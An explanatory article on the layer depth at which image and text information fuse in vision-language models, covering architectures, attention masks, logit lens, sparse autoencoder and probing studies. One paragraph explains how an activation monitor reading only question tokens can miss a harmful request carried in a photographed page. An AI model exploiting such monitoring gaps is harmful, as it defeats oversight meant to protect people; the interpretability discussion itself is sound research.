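# At which depth image and text information merge inside vision-language models

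## What fusion means inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text as output. These models can caption photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and answer questions about pictures. Developers build most of them by adding image input to a text-only language model that already predicts the next word of a text. According to *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), most current models share one template. An *image encoder* turns pixels into vectors. A *connector*, a small trained module, maps those vectors into the format the language model takes as input. The *language backbone*, a stack of transformer layers usually pre-trained on text, then processes image and text together and produces the answer.

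Information from the picture and information from the words come together somewhere in that stack. Researchers call this fusion, and they have tried to find the layers where it happens. The term can refer to at least three different events, which need not occur in the same layer, so it helps to follow a single question through a model before applying it.

### From pixels to the first word of the answer

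Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a brown dog on a lawn and asks, "What colour is the dog?" Liu, Li and colleagues introduced this open model in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), and many later studies of fusion use it, partly because its design is simple.

The image encoder takes a picture of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a grid of 24 by 24 square patches, 576 in all. According to the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), such an encoder then flattens each patch into a list of numbers, projects the list to a vector, and refines all the vectors together in its own transformer. Every patch can draw on every other patch there, so the vector for a patch of fur also carries some information about the ears, the lawn and the light. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) warns that when an experiment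 selects the vectors inside a box around an object, those vectors can hold information from outside the box.

LLaVA-1.5 takes its image encoder from CLIP, an earlier system with one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP's developers trained both encoders on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption would have similar vectors (Manea and Libovický, *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*, 2025). Training on captions has therefore already shaped the image vectors before the backbone receives them. But the image encoder learned to match CLIP's text encoder, and LLaVA-1.5's backbone is a different network, the language model Vicuna, with its own vector space.

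Hence the connector. In LLaVA-1.5 it is a network of two small layers that treats each patch vector separately. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the sizes for a backbone that works with vectors of 5,120 numbers: 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers go in, and 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers come out. Each of these now has the same length as the vector for a word and takes up one position in the input sequence. Such a position is an *image token*. The name misleads a little, because a text token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary and an image token in LLaVA-1.5 is just a vector, free to lie anywhere between the words. (Manea and Libovický list other models, SEED and AnyGPT among them, that do convert image features into discrete units.)

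The text takes a shorter route. The model splits the question into tokens and looks up a vector for each. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, write the whole preparation in three lines, with $I$ for the image and $\hat{T}$ for the text vectors:

$$V = \text{ImageEncoder}(I), \qquad \hat{V} = \text{MLP}(V), \qquad H = [\hat{V};\,\hat{T}]$$

The semicolon means concatenation, with one list placed after the other. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes the usual order as a system prompt in text, then the image tokens, then the question. A short marker after the question opens the model's turn, and the final position of that marker is the *last token*. All the information the model uses to produce the first word of its answer has to reach this position.

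The sequence then goes up through the backbone. At every layer each position holds one vector, its *hidden state*, also called an intermediate activation. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update that one layer makes as

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention module and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the feed-forward network. (They leave out normalisation and bias terms.) In words: new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output. A layer adds to what is already there, so something written at layer 3 can still be present at layer 20 unless a later layer cancels it.

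The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. It takes the hidden state at that position, with the attention output already added, and computes something from it without access to any other position. Attention does the opposite job. From each hidden state it computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $s$ with the key at each position $t$, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values with those weights. For a single attention head the weight is

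$$\alpha_{s,t} = \operatorname{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{q_s \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{s,t}\right)$$

with $d_h$ the length of the query and key vectors and $M$ a mask that the next part explains. A layer runs many heads side by side. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 of them per layer, each working with 128 numbers, and each can draw on different positions.

Zhang and colleagues point out that attention is the only module through which one position can affect another. If the hidden state at the word "dog" contains information about brown fur, an attention head at some layer either put it there or brought in the information it was computed from. This makes the search for the fusion layer workable, because researchers have only one kind of channel to watch or block.

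After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the last token by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The most probable entry is the first word of the answer, and it depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues show this with a question about the colour of a man's shirt. Given only the question, the model replies with a full sentence that starts with "The". When they add the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", it replies "Yellow." Experimenters who want to trace how the colour reaches the last token need the short form, because the model does not yet need the colour there when it is about to write "The".

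### What the causal mask permits

Language models learn by predicting each next token, which would be pointless if a position could copy the token it has to predict. The mask $M$ prevents this. It is 0 where position $t$ is at or before position $s$, and minus infinity where $t$ comes after $s$. Adding minus infinity to a score makes its weight exactly zero, so information can only move forward along the sequence.

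When the image comes first in the prompt, attention can copy information from the image tokens to the question's tokens, but not the other way. Changing the question from "What colour is the dog?" to "How many trees are there?" therefore leaves the hidden states at all 576 image positions unchanged at every layer. Because the backbone processes the image tokens independently of the question, information from the two can merge only at text positions.

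The mask also applies within the question. "Colour" comes before "dog", so at "colour" the model can tell that the question is about a colour but not whose. The image, the attribute and the object are all available only from "dog" onward. If the question comes before the image, the image tokens can attend to the question but the question tokens can't attend to the image, so any remaining combination of the two has to happen at the few text positions after the image.

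Some models do not apply the causal mask to the prompt. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with full attention across the image and the prompt and a causal mask only over the answer, so that image tokens can "lookahead" at the task and adjust to it. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) compares two related Google models. In Gemma 3, an intermediate case, the image tokens attend to each other in both directions but cannot attend to a question that follows them. In T5Gemma 2, the image and prompt go together into an encoder without a causal mask, so the image tokens do depend on the question. A description of what image tokens contain is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model's attention mask.

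### How images enter the backbone

LLaVA-1.5 is a *concatenation model*, which means it puts projected image tokens in the same input sequence as the text tokens of a pre-trained language model, whose layers then combine the information. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, put LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian in this class. The survey of visual grounding calls feeding the image in at the input "early fusion", which can be confusing because the term refers to where the image enters the model. At that point, the image and text vectors are only adjacent in the sequence, and no information has passed between them.

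*Cross-attention* models keep the image out of the sequence. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) froze a language model and inserted new layers between its existing ones. A separate module first condenses each picture to 64 vectors. In each new layer, the text positions supply the queries and the image supplies the keys and values, so the layer adds image information to the text but leaves the image vectors unchanged. The layer's output is multiplied by a gate, $\tanh(\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ starting at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original text-only one. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a similar design in Llama 3.2 11B, with a cross-attention layer at every fourth layer of its language model. The designers of such models partly determine the depth at which image and text merge,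 because image information can enter the text only at the layers they chose.

A third design delivers the image in instalments. *DeepStack* (2024) starts from a concatenation model and adds further visual vectors to the image positions after each of several early layers:

$$H^{1} = \text{Layer}_1(X) + X^{\text{stack}_1}, \qquad H^{2} = \text{Layer}_2(H^{1}) + X^{\text{stack}_2}, \;\ldots$$

Here $X$ holds the ordinary image tokens and each $X^{\text{stack}}$ holds extra ones. The model adds the extra vectors to existing positions, so the sequence gets no longer. Du and colleagues report that in the original version, the input layer receives 576 tokens from one 336-pixel view, and four later groups of 576 come from an enlarged 672-pixel version of the same picture. Qwen3-VL instead takes features from three levels of its image encoder, passes each through its own connector and adds them at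 the first three layers of the backbone (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). Du and colleagues describe Granite Vision as having seven later points where extra vectors enter. This design makes fusion harder to measure. In Qwen3-VL, for example, a change in an image token's hidden state between layers 1 and 3 may come from computation in the backbone or from newly added encoder features, and the hidden state alone is not enough to distinguish them.

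*Native multimodal models* learn to process images and text in one network from the start. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) names Fuyu and EVE as early examples, which feed image patches straight into the language model's transformer with no separate image encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) calls such models encoder-free and notes that one transformer then has to handle both kinds of input. Zhu and Wu define the class a little more broadly, allowing a visual front end as long as it learns together with the rest of the model. Their definition makes native models harder to separate from concatenation models. Qwen3-VL, for example, starts from a pre-trained encoder and a pre-trained language model, as LLaVA does. But after a warm-up that trained only the connector, the Qwen Team trained all of its parts together on about a trillion tokens before the longer-context stages.

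Without an encoder, the backbone's own layers have to turn pixels into edges, textures and objects. So it is reasonable to expect fusion to look different in these models, but this has to be measured.

### Alignment, transfer and readout

When a concatenation model with a causal mask processes the brown dog example, three separate things that might be called fusion can happen in its backbone.

The hidden states at the image positions may come to resemble those of words with the same meaning. At the input, the vector for a patch of fur is whatever the connector produced. Some layers later, it may be close to the hidden state for "brown" or "dog". *Alignment* here means that image and text with the same meaning have similar hidden states. (This is unrelated to making AI systems behave as people intend. Liu and colleagues also use the word for the training stage that fits the connector to the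 language model, but a model that has been through that stage may show little alignment at any given layer.) Training rewards predicting the right next word and has no term that rewards image tokens for resembling words, so how closely they do, and at which layers, has to be measured.

Fusion may instead mean *transfer*, in which attention copies information from image positions to text positions. For example, at some layer a head at the position of "dog" gives high weight to the patches that show the animal, and from that layer on the hidden state at "dog" contains information about its brown fur.

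The answer still has to reach the end of the prompt. In this step, called *readout*, the last token collects "brown" at some layer from whichever tokens hold it, and the output matrix can then turn it into a word. Readout can follow two routes. On the *text-mediated pathway*, the colour first moves into the question's tokens, and the last token collects it from there. On the *direct pathway*, the last token collects it straight from the image tokens. Because the last token is also a text position, transfer and readout are the same step on this pathway.

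Attention at layer $\ell$ operates on the hidden states output by layer $\ell-1$, so on the text-mediated pathway, transfer always comes at least one layer before readout. For example, if the colour reaches "dog" in layer 10, the last token can pick it up from there in layer 11 at the earliest.

Alignment is not constrained in this way. When an attention head copies a value from one position to another, it multiplies the value by learned matrices, which can change how the information is represented. The image token for a patch of fur could therefore encode its colour in a form that resembles no word, and the head could still deliver something to "dog" that later layers can use. An image token might also resemble "brown" perfectly, but that resemblance contributes nothing to the answer if no text position ever attends to the token.

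Suppose that a hypothetical 32-layer model moves the colour into the question at layer 10, its image tokens become recognisably word-like at layer 18, and its last token picks up the answer at layer 22. A researcher who blocks attention from the question to the image will report layer 10, one who compares image and text vectors will report layer 18, and one who tracks the last token will report layer 22. All three measurements are correct, but a reader who takes each one as the layer where fusion happens will think they disagree.

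The numbers would be different for other questions. Answering "Is there a dog?" takes less information from the image than answering "Is the dog to the left of the tree?", and the architecture doesn't require a model to handle both at the same depth. Information could also transfer in more than one step, with general information about the scene moving at one layer and the details of the dog at another.

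### Relative depth, and what depends on it

Models differ in their number of layers, so layer numbers are hard to compare between them. *Relative depth* is the layer number divided by the number of layers. *ViCA* (2026) lists 32 layers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and 40 for the 13-billion-parameter version. Layer 12 therefore has a relative depth of 12/32, or 0.38, in the smaller model and 12/40, or 0.30, in the larger. Layer 15 of the larger model has the same relative depth as layer 12 of the smaller.

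Relative depth is a convenient but rough measure. Some authors count the input as layer 0 and others give that number to the first real layer, which shifts every value in a 32-layer model by 0.03, so differences of that size mean little. The measure also covers only the backbone and leaves out the image encoder, which has 24 layers in LLaVA-1.5. At layer 3 of that model's backbone, a relative depth of 0.09, an image has already passed through most of the encoder as well, whereas at the same depth in a 32-layer encoder-free model it has passed through only three layers in total.

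The depth of fusion matters to anyone who wants to read or change a model's activations. For example, a monitor may be a small classifier that checks hidden states for signs of a harmful request. If a user photographs a page of dangerous instructions and types "Explain step 2 in more detail," the typed words are innocent, and a monitor that reads only the question's tokens at a layer before transfer has no access to what makes the request dangerous. Monitoring the image tokens helps in this case, but under a causal mask their activations are the same for every question that follows. A photograph of cleaning products yields identical image-token activations whether the user then asks how to store them safely or how to make a poisonous gas from them. Gu and colleagues ran into the same limit with a small trained gate that scores image tokens after the fifth layer and deletes those with low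 scores. In T5Gemma 2 the gate uses hidden states that already reflect the question, whereas in Gemma 3 they reflect only the image. The effect of an intervention also depends on its depth. Overwriting the image tokens after transfer to the text positions is complete does not change the answer, and an edit to the question's tokens before transfer can be undone when the image information arrives a few layers later.

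## Reading image tokens with the logit lens

The simplest test for alignment is to take the hidden state at an image position and check which word it resembles. Researchers can apply the model's output matrix, which normally scores the next word from the last token's final hidden state, to a hidden state from any other layer or position. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020 for text-only models, under the name *logit lens* (logits are the raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities). Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, write it as

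$$p(\cdot \mid h_t^{\ell}) = \operatorname{softmax}(O\,h_t^{\ell})$$

where $O$ is the output matrix and $h_t^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The method needs no training.

Suppose a toy model has a three-word vocabulary and hidden states of three numbers. Its output matrix has the row (1, 0.5, 0) for "brown", (0, 1, 0) for "grass" and (−0.5, 1, 0) for "the". After layer 25, the image token for a patch of the dog's fur has the hidden state (2, 1, 0). The score for "brown" is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.5, and the other two words score 1 and 0. Softmax raises *e* to each score, which gives 12.18, 2.72 and 1.00, and divides each result by their total, 15.90. The probabilities are 0.77 for "brown", 0.17 for "grass" and 0.06 for "the", so the lens's top word for the patch is "brown".

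Suppose the same token had the hidden state (0.2, 0.4, 3) after layer 3. The scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, which give probabilities of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.31, so no word stands out. The third number is large and could be how the model encodes brown at this depth, but the output matrix has only zeros in its third column, so that number doesn't affect the scores. A trained probe could still detect it. Real output matrices are less tidy, but the lens can still only pick up information that is already in the form the final layer uses to represent words. This limitation accounts for much of the disagreement about when alignment begins.

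### Words at image positions

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tried the logit lens on LLaVA-1.5's image tokens and were surprised to find that it worked. At a text position, training pushes the hidden state towards the next word, so intermediate layers often hold a rough prediction of that word. LLaVA-1.5 had no such training at its image positions, which gave some reason to expect the lens to fail there.

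The test used 170 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The chosen objects filled about half the width and a third of the height of the picture. At every layer, the logit lens gave the top-scoring word for each patch of the object. In the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the patches gave the object's name. The best layer was on average 25.7 out of 33, a relative depth of about 0.8. In the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, tested on 253 images, the rate was only 6.5%, and the best layer was on average 25.1 out of 29.

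The count is strict because it includes only patches that decode to the name of the object's class. Many patches decoded to something more specific. In a photograph of a patterned sweater, Neo and colleagues found "swe", the start of "sweater", as well as "diam" and "cross", which describe the pattern. Some patches of another image decoded to the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. So 23.7% probably understates how many of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens resemble a fitting word, even though choosing the best layer separately for each image raises the figure slightly.

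An average best layer also hides a lot of variation. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies the lens to patches inside three labelled objects. The patches of a plate were unreadable in the early layers and gave "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward. For a hat and a bowl, the object's name was already at the top in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appeared later. Three objects can only illustrate the point, but they count against the idea that image tokens become readable as words at a single layer.

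### The semantic hub

Wu and colleagues fit these readings into a wider theory. Under their *semantic hub hypothesis*, a language model maps inputs with the same meaning to nearby hidden states in its intermediate layers, whatever form the inputs take. The name comes from a neuroscience theory about a brain region that combines information from different senses. When the text model Llama-3 processed Chinese, for example, its hidden states between layers 17 and 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself.

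For images, they ran 1,000 COCO photographs and their captions through LLaVA-7B and the native multimodal model Chameleon-7B. At each layer they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of an image and its caption, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They then subtracted the average similarity between mismatched images and captions, because the hidden states in a layer often share a large common component that can make any two of them look alike. Matching pairs were still more similar than mismatched ones. The same test on English and Chinese translations had given the largest gap in the middle layers.

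They also simplified the dog question by giving LLaVA images of plain red, green, blue or black and applying the logit lens to the image tokens. In the intermediate layers, the top word was the correct colour name at up to a little over 20% of positions. This is far above chance for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries, but roughly four in five tokens still did not decode to the only colour in the image.

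Chameleon's results were harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues compared the lens probability of each patch's own object label with that of a random label. In LLaVA the correct label was far ahead. In Chameleon it was ahead at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. (A coarser test, which used all the nouns in the caption, did favour the matching caption in both models.)

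Yet English words could steer Chameleon. The researchers showed it an image with two colours and, from a chosen layer upward, replaced the hidden states at the patches of one colour with the output-matrix row for a new colour word minus the row for the old one. Then they asked the model which two colours were in the image. They counted a success only if it named both the new colour and the one they had left alone, which rules out the inserted word leaking into the answer everywhere. At the best layer, more than 80% of the 48 combinations succeeded.

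These two results are compatible because the lens tests whether Chameleon's own image tokens resemble English words, while the steering experiment tests whether later layers can use an English word vector at an image position. Later layers could do so even if no photograph ever produced such a vector. Chameleon's image tokens may look less like words because the model was trained to predict the next piece of an image as well as the next word, which could push the hidden state at an image position towards an image code. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since steering involved four plain colours and the lens test involved every kind of object in COCO. The steering experiment therefore supports a shared space in Chameleon, but it provides little evidence about the layer at which images enter that space.

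### Late alignment or alignment from layer one

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) objected to the logit lens because early layers do not work in the space of output words. They used sparse autoencoders to get a reference for each layer.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train on the hidden states of one layer. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, so researchers can give each of these a short description. An autoencoder trained only on text will rebuild a text-like hidden state accurately from a few features, but it will make large errors or need many features when a hidden state is unlike anything in text.

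Such autoencoders already existed for every layer of Gemma-2-2b, a text-only model from Google. Venhoff and colleagues joined this model to CLIP's image encoder with a single linear map and trained only the map. Because the language model stayed frozen, its autoencoders still fitted it, and any match between image tokens and text features had to come from the map or from the model's original text processing. Their main measure was the average squared error over the $N$ image tokens $V_\ell^i$ at layer $\ell$:

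$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert V_\ell^i - \text{SAE}_\ell(V_\ell^i) \right\rVert_2^2$$

They also measured the share of features that were active, and asked GPT-4o whether the descriptions of the strongest features matched anything in the picture. All three measures converged at around layer 18 of 26, a relative depth of 0.69. They concluded that image tokens are misaligned with text in the earlier layers. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same delay in Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, but a LLaMA model's image tokens did not converge at any depth. Training the connector with an added penalty that pushed image tokens towards the autoencoder's features made the tokens match text from the first layer. The delay therefore results at least partly from how developers train connectors.

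Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, reached the opposite conclusion by generating images from the hidden states of words. They took a word such as "Jupiter" and recorded its hidden state at a chosen layer of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They subtracted the average over 100 other words to leave what is specific to Jupiter. Then they started from a plain grey image and adjusted it over 600 steps so that its image tokens, minus those of the grey image, pointed in the same direction as the word's hidden state, minus the average. Finally, they asked a different model, GPT-5, to guess what the resulting image showed.

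An optimiser can often find meaningless patterns that push a network's activations towards any chosen target. To make such patterns less likely, the researchers built each image from components at many resolutions, and randomly shifted it and added noise during the optimisation. If GPT-5 recognises Jupiter in the image, the pattern is not specific to Gemma.

GPT-5 recognised over 70% of the images made at layer 1 for seasons, over half of those for animals and for activities, and over 30% of those for celebrations. Images for famous people and nationalities failed at every layer. Recognition collapsed for nearly all categories in layers 15 and 20 and recovered only partly in layers 25 and 30. InternVL 3 8B, tested only on animals, showed no such collapse, so the collapse may be specific to Gemma 3. The method can demonstrate alignment but can't rule it out, since an image may have failed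 only because the optimisation did.

The percentages need some discounting. GPT-5 received the category as a hint ("What animal is in the image…"), and without it only the animals were reliably recognisable. Blind guessing would score about 25% on seasons, since there are only four. Some images contained written text describing the concept instead of depicting it, and Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many. Such an image shows that Gemma links printed words with typed ones at layer 1, which is different from linking a picture of a planet with its name.

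A simpler check in the same paper, which doesn't depend on synthetic images, compared the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit. In Gemma's early layers, each word was more similar to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. In the middle layers, both words were more similar to white noise than to any photograph. The raw similarities fluctuated from layer to layer, and only the comparison between the two fruits was reliable.

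Much of the conflict between Venhoff and Wybitul comes from a difference in what their methods subtract. Suppose that in an early layer the same large vector separates every image token from the text tokens, but the difference between an apple and an orange points the same way in images as in text. Venhoff's autoencoder, trained on text, fails on the displaced vectors. Wybitul and colleagues subtract the displacement first and find a match. Both results would be correct, because image tokens can have the same arrangement as text tokens in layers before they move to the same location.

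*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) shows where image and text tokens lie relative to each other by projecting each layer's hidden states onto the three directions along which they vary most. In a concatenation model, the two groups of tokens start apart and gradually merge, but in models that inject the image separately at each layer, they stay apart. Three directions out of thousands can't reveal much about individual concepts, but they are likely to reveal an offset from the text tokens that the image tokens share.

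### Changing the lens

*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on how much the lens matters, applying three lenses to the same image tokens. The first is the logit lens. The second, *EmbeddingLens*, compares a hidden state with the vocabulary's input vectors instead of the output matrix. The third, *LatentLens*, is the paper's own method. The researchers ran about three million short image descriptions through the language model and stored the hidden states of the words at eight layers. For any image token, LatentLens finds the stored states with the highest cosine similarity, from any of these layers, and returns the corresponding words and the sentences containing them. For a patch of a church tower, it returned "clocks", from a description of a stone tower with gold clocks.

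Researchers built nine models by joining three frozen language models to three frozen image encoders, training only the connectors. They also tested six existing models, including LLaVA-1.5. GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words for a patch was related to the picture, and it agreed with human judges in 84% of 1,020 cases. Averaged over all models and layers, GPT-5 rated 68% of image tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens.

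The figures by layer bear most directly on the question of depth. In the nine purpose-built models, the logit lens made fewer than 25% of image tokens interpretable in the lower layers. In most of them the share then rose steeply, to between 60% and 80% at layers 24 and 30 of the models built on the language model OLMo. Anyone with only this lens would report late alignment. With LatentLens, the share was between 60% and 85% in almost every model at every layer, including the input. For some models the logit lens barely worked at any depth, as the averages over layers show for four of the nine:

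| Image encoder | Language model | LatentLens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | OLMo-7B | 72.3% | 34.3% | 25.2% |
| SigLIP | Qwen2-7B | 74.3% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| DINOv2 | LLaMA3-8B | 77.4% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| SigLIP | LLaMA3-8B | 62.3% | 7.1% | 8.9% |

The tuned lens is meant to repair the logit lens. For each layer, it learns a correction that makes the early hidden state predict the model's final output at that position. This correction, which could in principle solve the problem of the third number in the toy example, improved results slightly in one model and worsened them in the other three, probably because the final output at an image position doesn't describe the patch. Krojer and colleagues saw this with pictures of printed words. On a patch where LatentLens returned "couch", the logit lens gave "es" or "potato", which are possible continuations of the word.

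Results for the six existing models were more mixed. LatentLens made 86% of image tokens interpretable in Molmo-7B-D and 55% to 62% in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33% to 35% in LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In November 2026 the researchers traced the worst drops to a few stored text states that were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. After they rescaled every dimension to remove what the tokens have in common, the share of interpretable tokens in the three affected models stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across all layers. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports a similar problem with the logit lens. In layers 26 to 28, image tokens decoded to commas, articles and prepositions until the researchers removed a component shared with text in general, after which words like "bench" and "refrigerator" appeared. Image tokens can therefore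 look unaligned with text when they are aligned, in late layers too.

LatentLens has its own bias. Its stored sentences all describe pictures, so even a poor match tends to be a visual word, and the judge accepted words for things elsewhere in the image. Krojer and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how much this inflates the figures by testing a connector after only 100 training steps, when the judge still found about 12% of its tokens interpretable. This is far below 68%, so leniency explains only a small part of the result. But it also means that the 7% for LLaMA3 under the logit lens may reflect no readable content, and that the 68% is not comparable to the 23.7% reported by Neo and colleagues, who required the exact name of the object.

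A difference in layers may also explain Venhoff's result. Image tokens at the input mostly resembled text states from the middle of the language model, often layer 8 or 16, and hardly resembled text at the input. Krojer and colleagues call this the *Mid-Layer Leap*. A word's representation at the input doesn't yet reflect its context, and the model needs several layers to add it. The image encoder has already done similar work on the image tokens. An autoencoder for layer 2 compares an image token with text at layer 2, so it would show a mismatch even if the token closely resembled text at layer 8.

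Vector length may have added to that mismatch. Krojer and colleagues found that image token vectors were often ten to a hundred times longer than text token vectors. Venhoff's error formula does not divide by length, so if Gemma's image vectors are similarly long, the same proportional error on a vector ten times as long produces an error value a hundred times as large. Length wouldn't affect their third measure, the match between feature descriptions and the picture, as directly, so it is unlikely to account for the whole delay.

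Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, independently reached the view that image tokens enter the language model in a form suited to its middle layers. They, too, compared hidden states with input word vectors, which recovered more object names than the logit lens did in the shallow and middle layers. But they also found that the tokens changed with depth. Only about 2% of the tokens inside an object had its name among their five nearest words at the input, compared with about 10% after layer 7. They also estimate that only about 60% of image tokens carry information specific to the image. The rest are almost the same for every image, which limits how many tokens any lens could read.

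The late onset seen with the logit lens is largely a product of the lens. When Krojer and colleagues kept the models, tokens and judge fixed and changed only the reference vectors, most of the gap between early and late layers disappeared. A narrower finding still seems sound, which is that image tokens come to resemble *output* words late, at a relative depth of about 0.7 to 0.9 in the models where they do so at all. But in the concatenation models tested so far, image tokens resemble text in context from the input onward, so much of the alignment happens in the image encoder and the connector, before the backbone. Training the connector on captions seems to produce this alignment. When Krojer and colleagues instead trained a connector only to identify whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, the share of interpretable image tokens fell by 34 percentage points.

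### Readable and used

Even a perfect lens would not show that any later step depends on the resemblance it finds. Neo and colleagues found a case where no later step seemed to depend on it. In a picture of several apples, some background patches decoded to numbers, as if they held a count. When they replaced those image tokens with an average token, the model's description did not change, and the numbers still appeared under the lens. They suggest that the language model produces such numbers as a by-product of its own processing.

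The models built by Krojer and colleagues also show that a model can have interpretable image tokens and still write poor captions. Models using DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text, had image tokens about as interpretable as those of models using CLIP or SigLIP, but their captions scored around 4.4 out of 10, against 6.6 to 7.1 for the others. The researchers say they do not know whether the words LatentLens finds influence the model's output. They tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but some models behaved oddly, and they left the results out as too preliminary.

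Wu and colleagues' colour experiment comes closer to testing what the model uses, because it changed the model's answer. But they inserted the word vectors themselves, and the vectors that photographs produce may work differently. Researchers have to interfere with the model's ordinary processing to find out what it uses without such insertions. Neo and colleagues did this by blocking attention from an object's patches to the last token. Blocking did the most damage in the middle-to-late layers, though later experiments that swap activations between images conflict with that result.

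## Probes, similarity and information measures across layers

The logit lens misses any information that a layer encodes differently from output words. Researchers can instead train a small classifier to look for it, or compare whole sets of hidden states without decoding them. They can also use information theory to estimate how much the image positions and the text positions each reveal about the answer.

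### What a linear probe can detect

A *linear probe* turns a hidden state $h$ into a score for each possible label, and the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid h) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Researchers run the frozen model on labelled images, record the hidden states at one layer, and adjust the probe's weights $W$ and constants $b$ until the correct labels get high probabilities. Then they measure the probe's accuracy on new images and repeat the procedure for the other layers.

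In the toy model used earlier for the logit lens, the image token for the dog's fur had the hidden state (0.2, 0.4, 3) after layer 3, and the lens did not use the third number. A yes-or-no probe for "brown" could detect the colour that the lens missed by learning the weights (0, 0, 1) and the constant −2. The fur then scores 3 − 2 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. A patch of lawn with the state (0.3, 0.5, 0.5) scores −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18.

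But researchers fit the probe's weights to their labels, and the model's later layers may never use that third number. The probe would be equally accurate either way, so high accuracy shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that no weighted sum can separate.

*How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (Yu and Lee, 2025) clearly shows that a hidden state can contain image information the model doesn't use for its answer. Yu and Lee gave LLaVA-1.5 photographs of dogs, always with the question "Does this image show an animal?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. At each of the 32 layers, they trained a probe to identify the breed from the last token's hidden state. The probes could do this even though the correct answer was "yes" for every breed. Because the question never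 changed, the breed information can only have come from the image. Accuracy was already rising slightly in layers 1 and 2, which suggests that some visual information reaches the last token almost immediately.

### Changing the prompt under a fixed probe

Yu and Lee then kept the probes fixed and changed the question. In some versions they replaced words without changing the meaning, such as "picture" for "image" or "feature" for "show". In another they asked about a plane instead of an animal, so the right answer became "no". In a third type they asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no. They kept only the photographs for which the model gave the expected answer to both the original and the changed question.

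In layers 1 to 4, the changes made little difference to the probes. After that they mattered a lot, and at layer 13 replacing a single verb cut accuracy by about 40%. From around layer 14, accuracy recovered for the reworded questions but stayed low for the question about a plane. With the 1-or-0 format it rose between layers 12 and 15, then fell. Yu and Lee interpret these patterns as a sequence of stages, which they also find in Qwen2-VL, at different depths:

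| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Relative depth | Qwen2-VL-7B | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1–4 | 0.03–0.13 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Joining words and image | 5–11 | 0.16–0.34 | 2–10 | 0.07–0.36 |
| Reasoning about the answer | 12–15 | 0.38–0.47 | 10–20 | 0.36–0.71 |
| Answer decoding | 16–32 | 0.50–1.00 | 21–28 | 0.75–1.00 |

The stage boundaries are approximate, and elsewhere the paper places the joining stage in LLaVA-1.5 at layers 5 to 13, which overlaps with the reasoning stage. Still, joining ends at about the same relative depth in both models, which differ more in how long the reasoning stage lasts.

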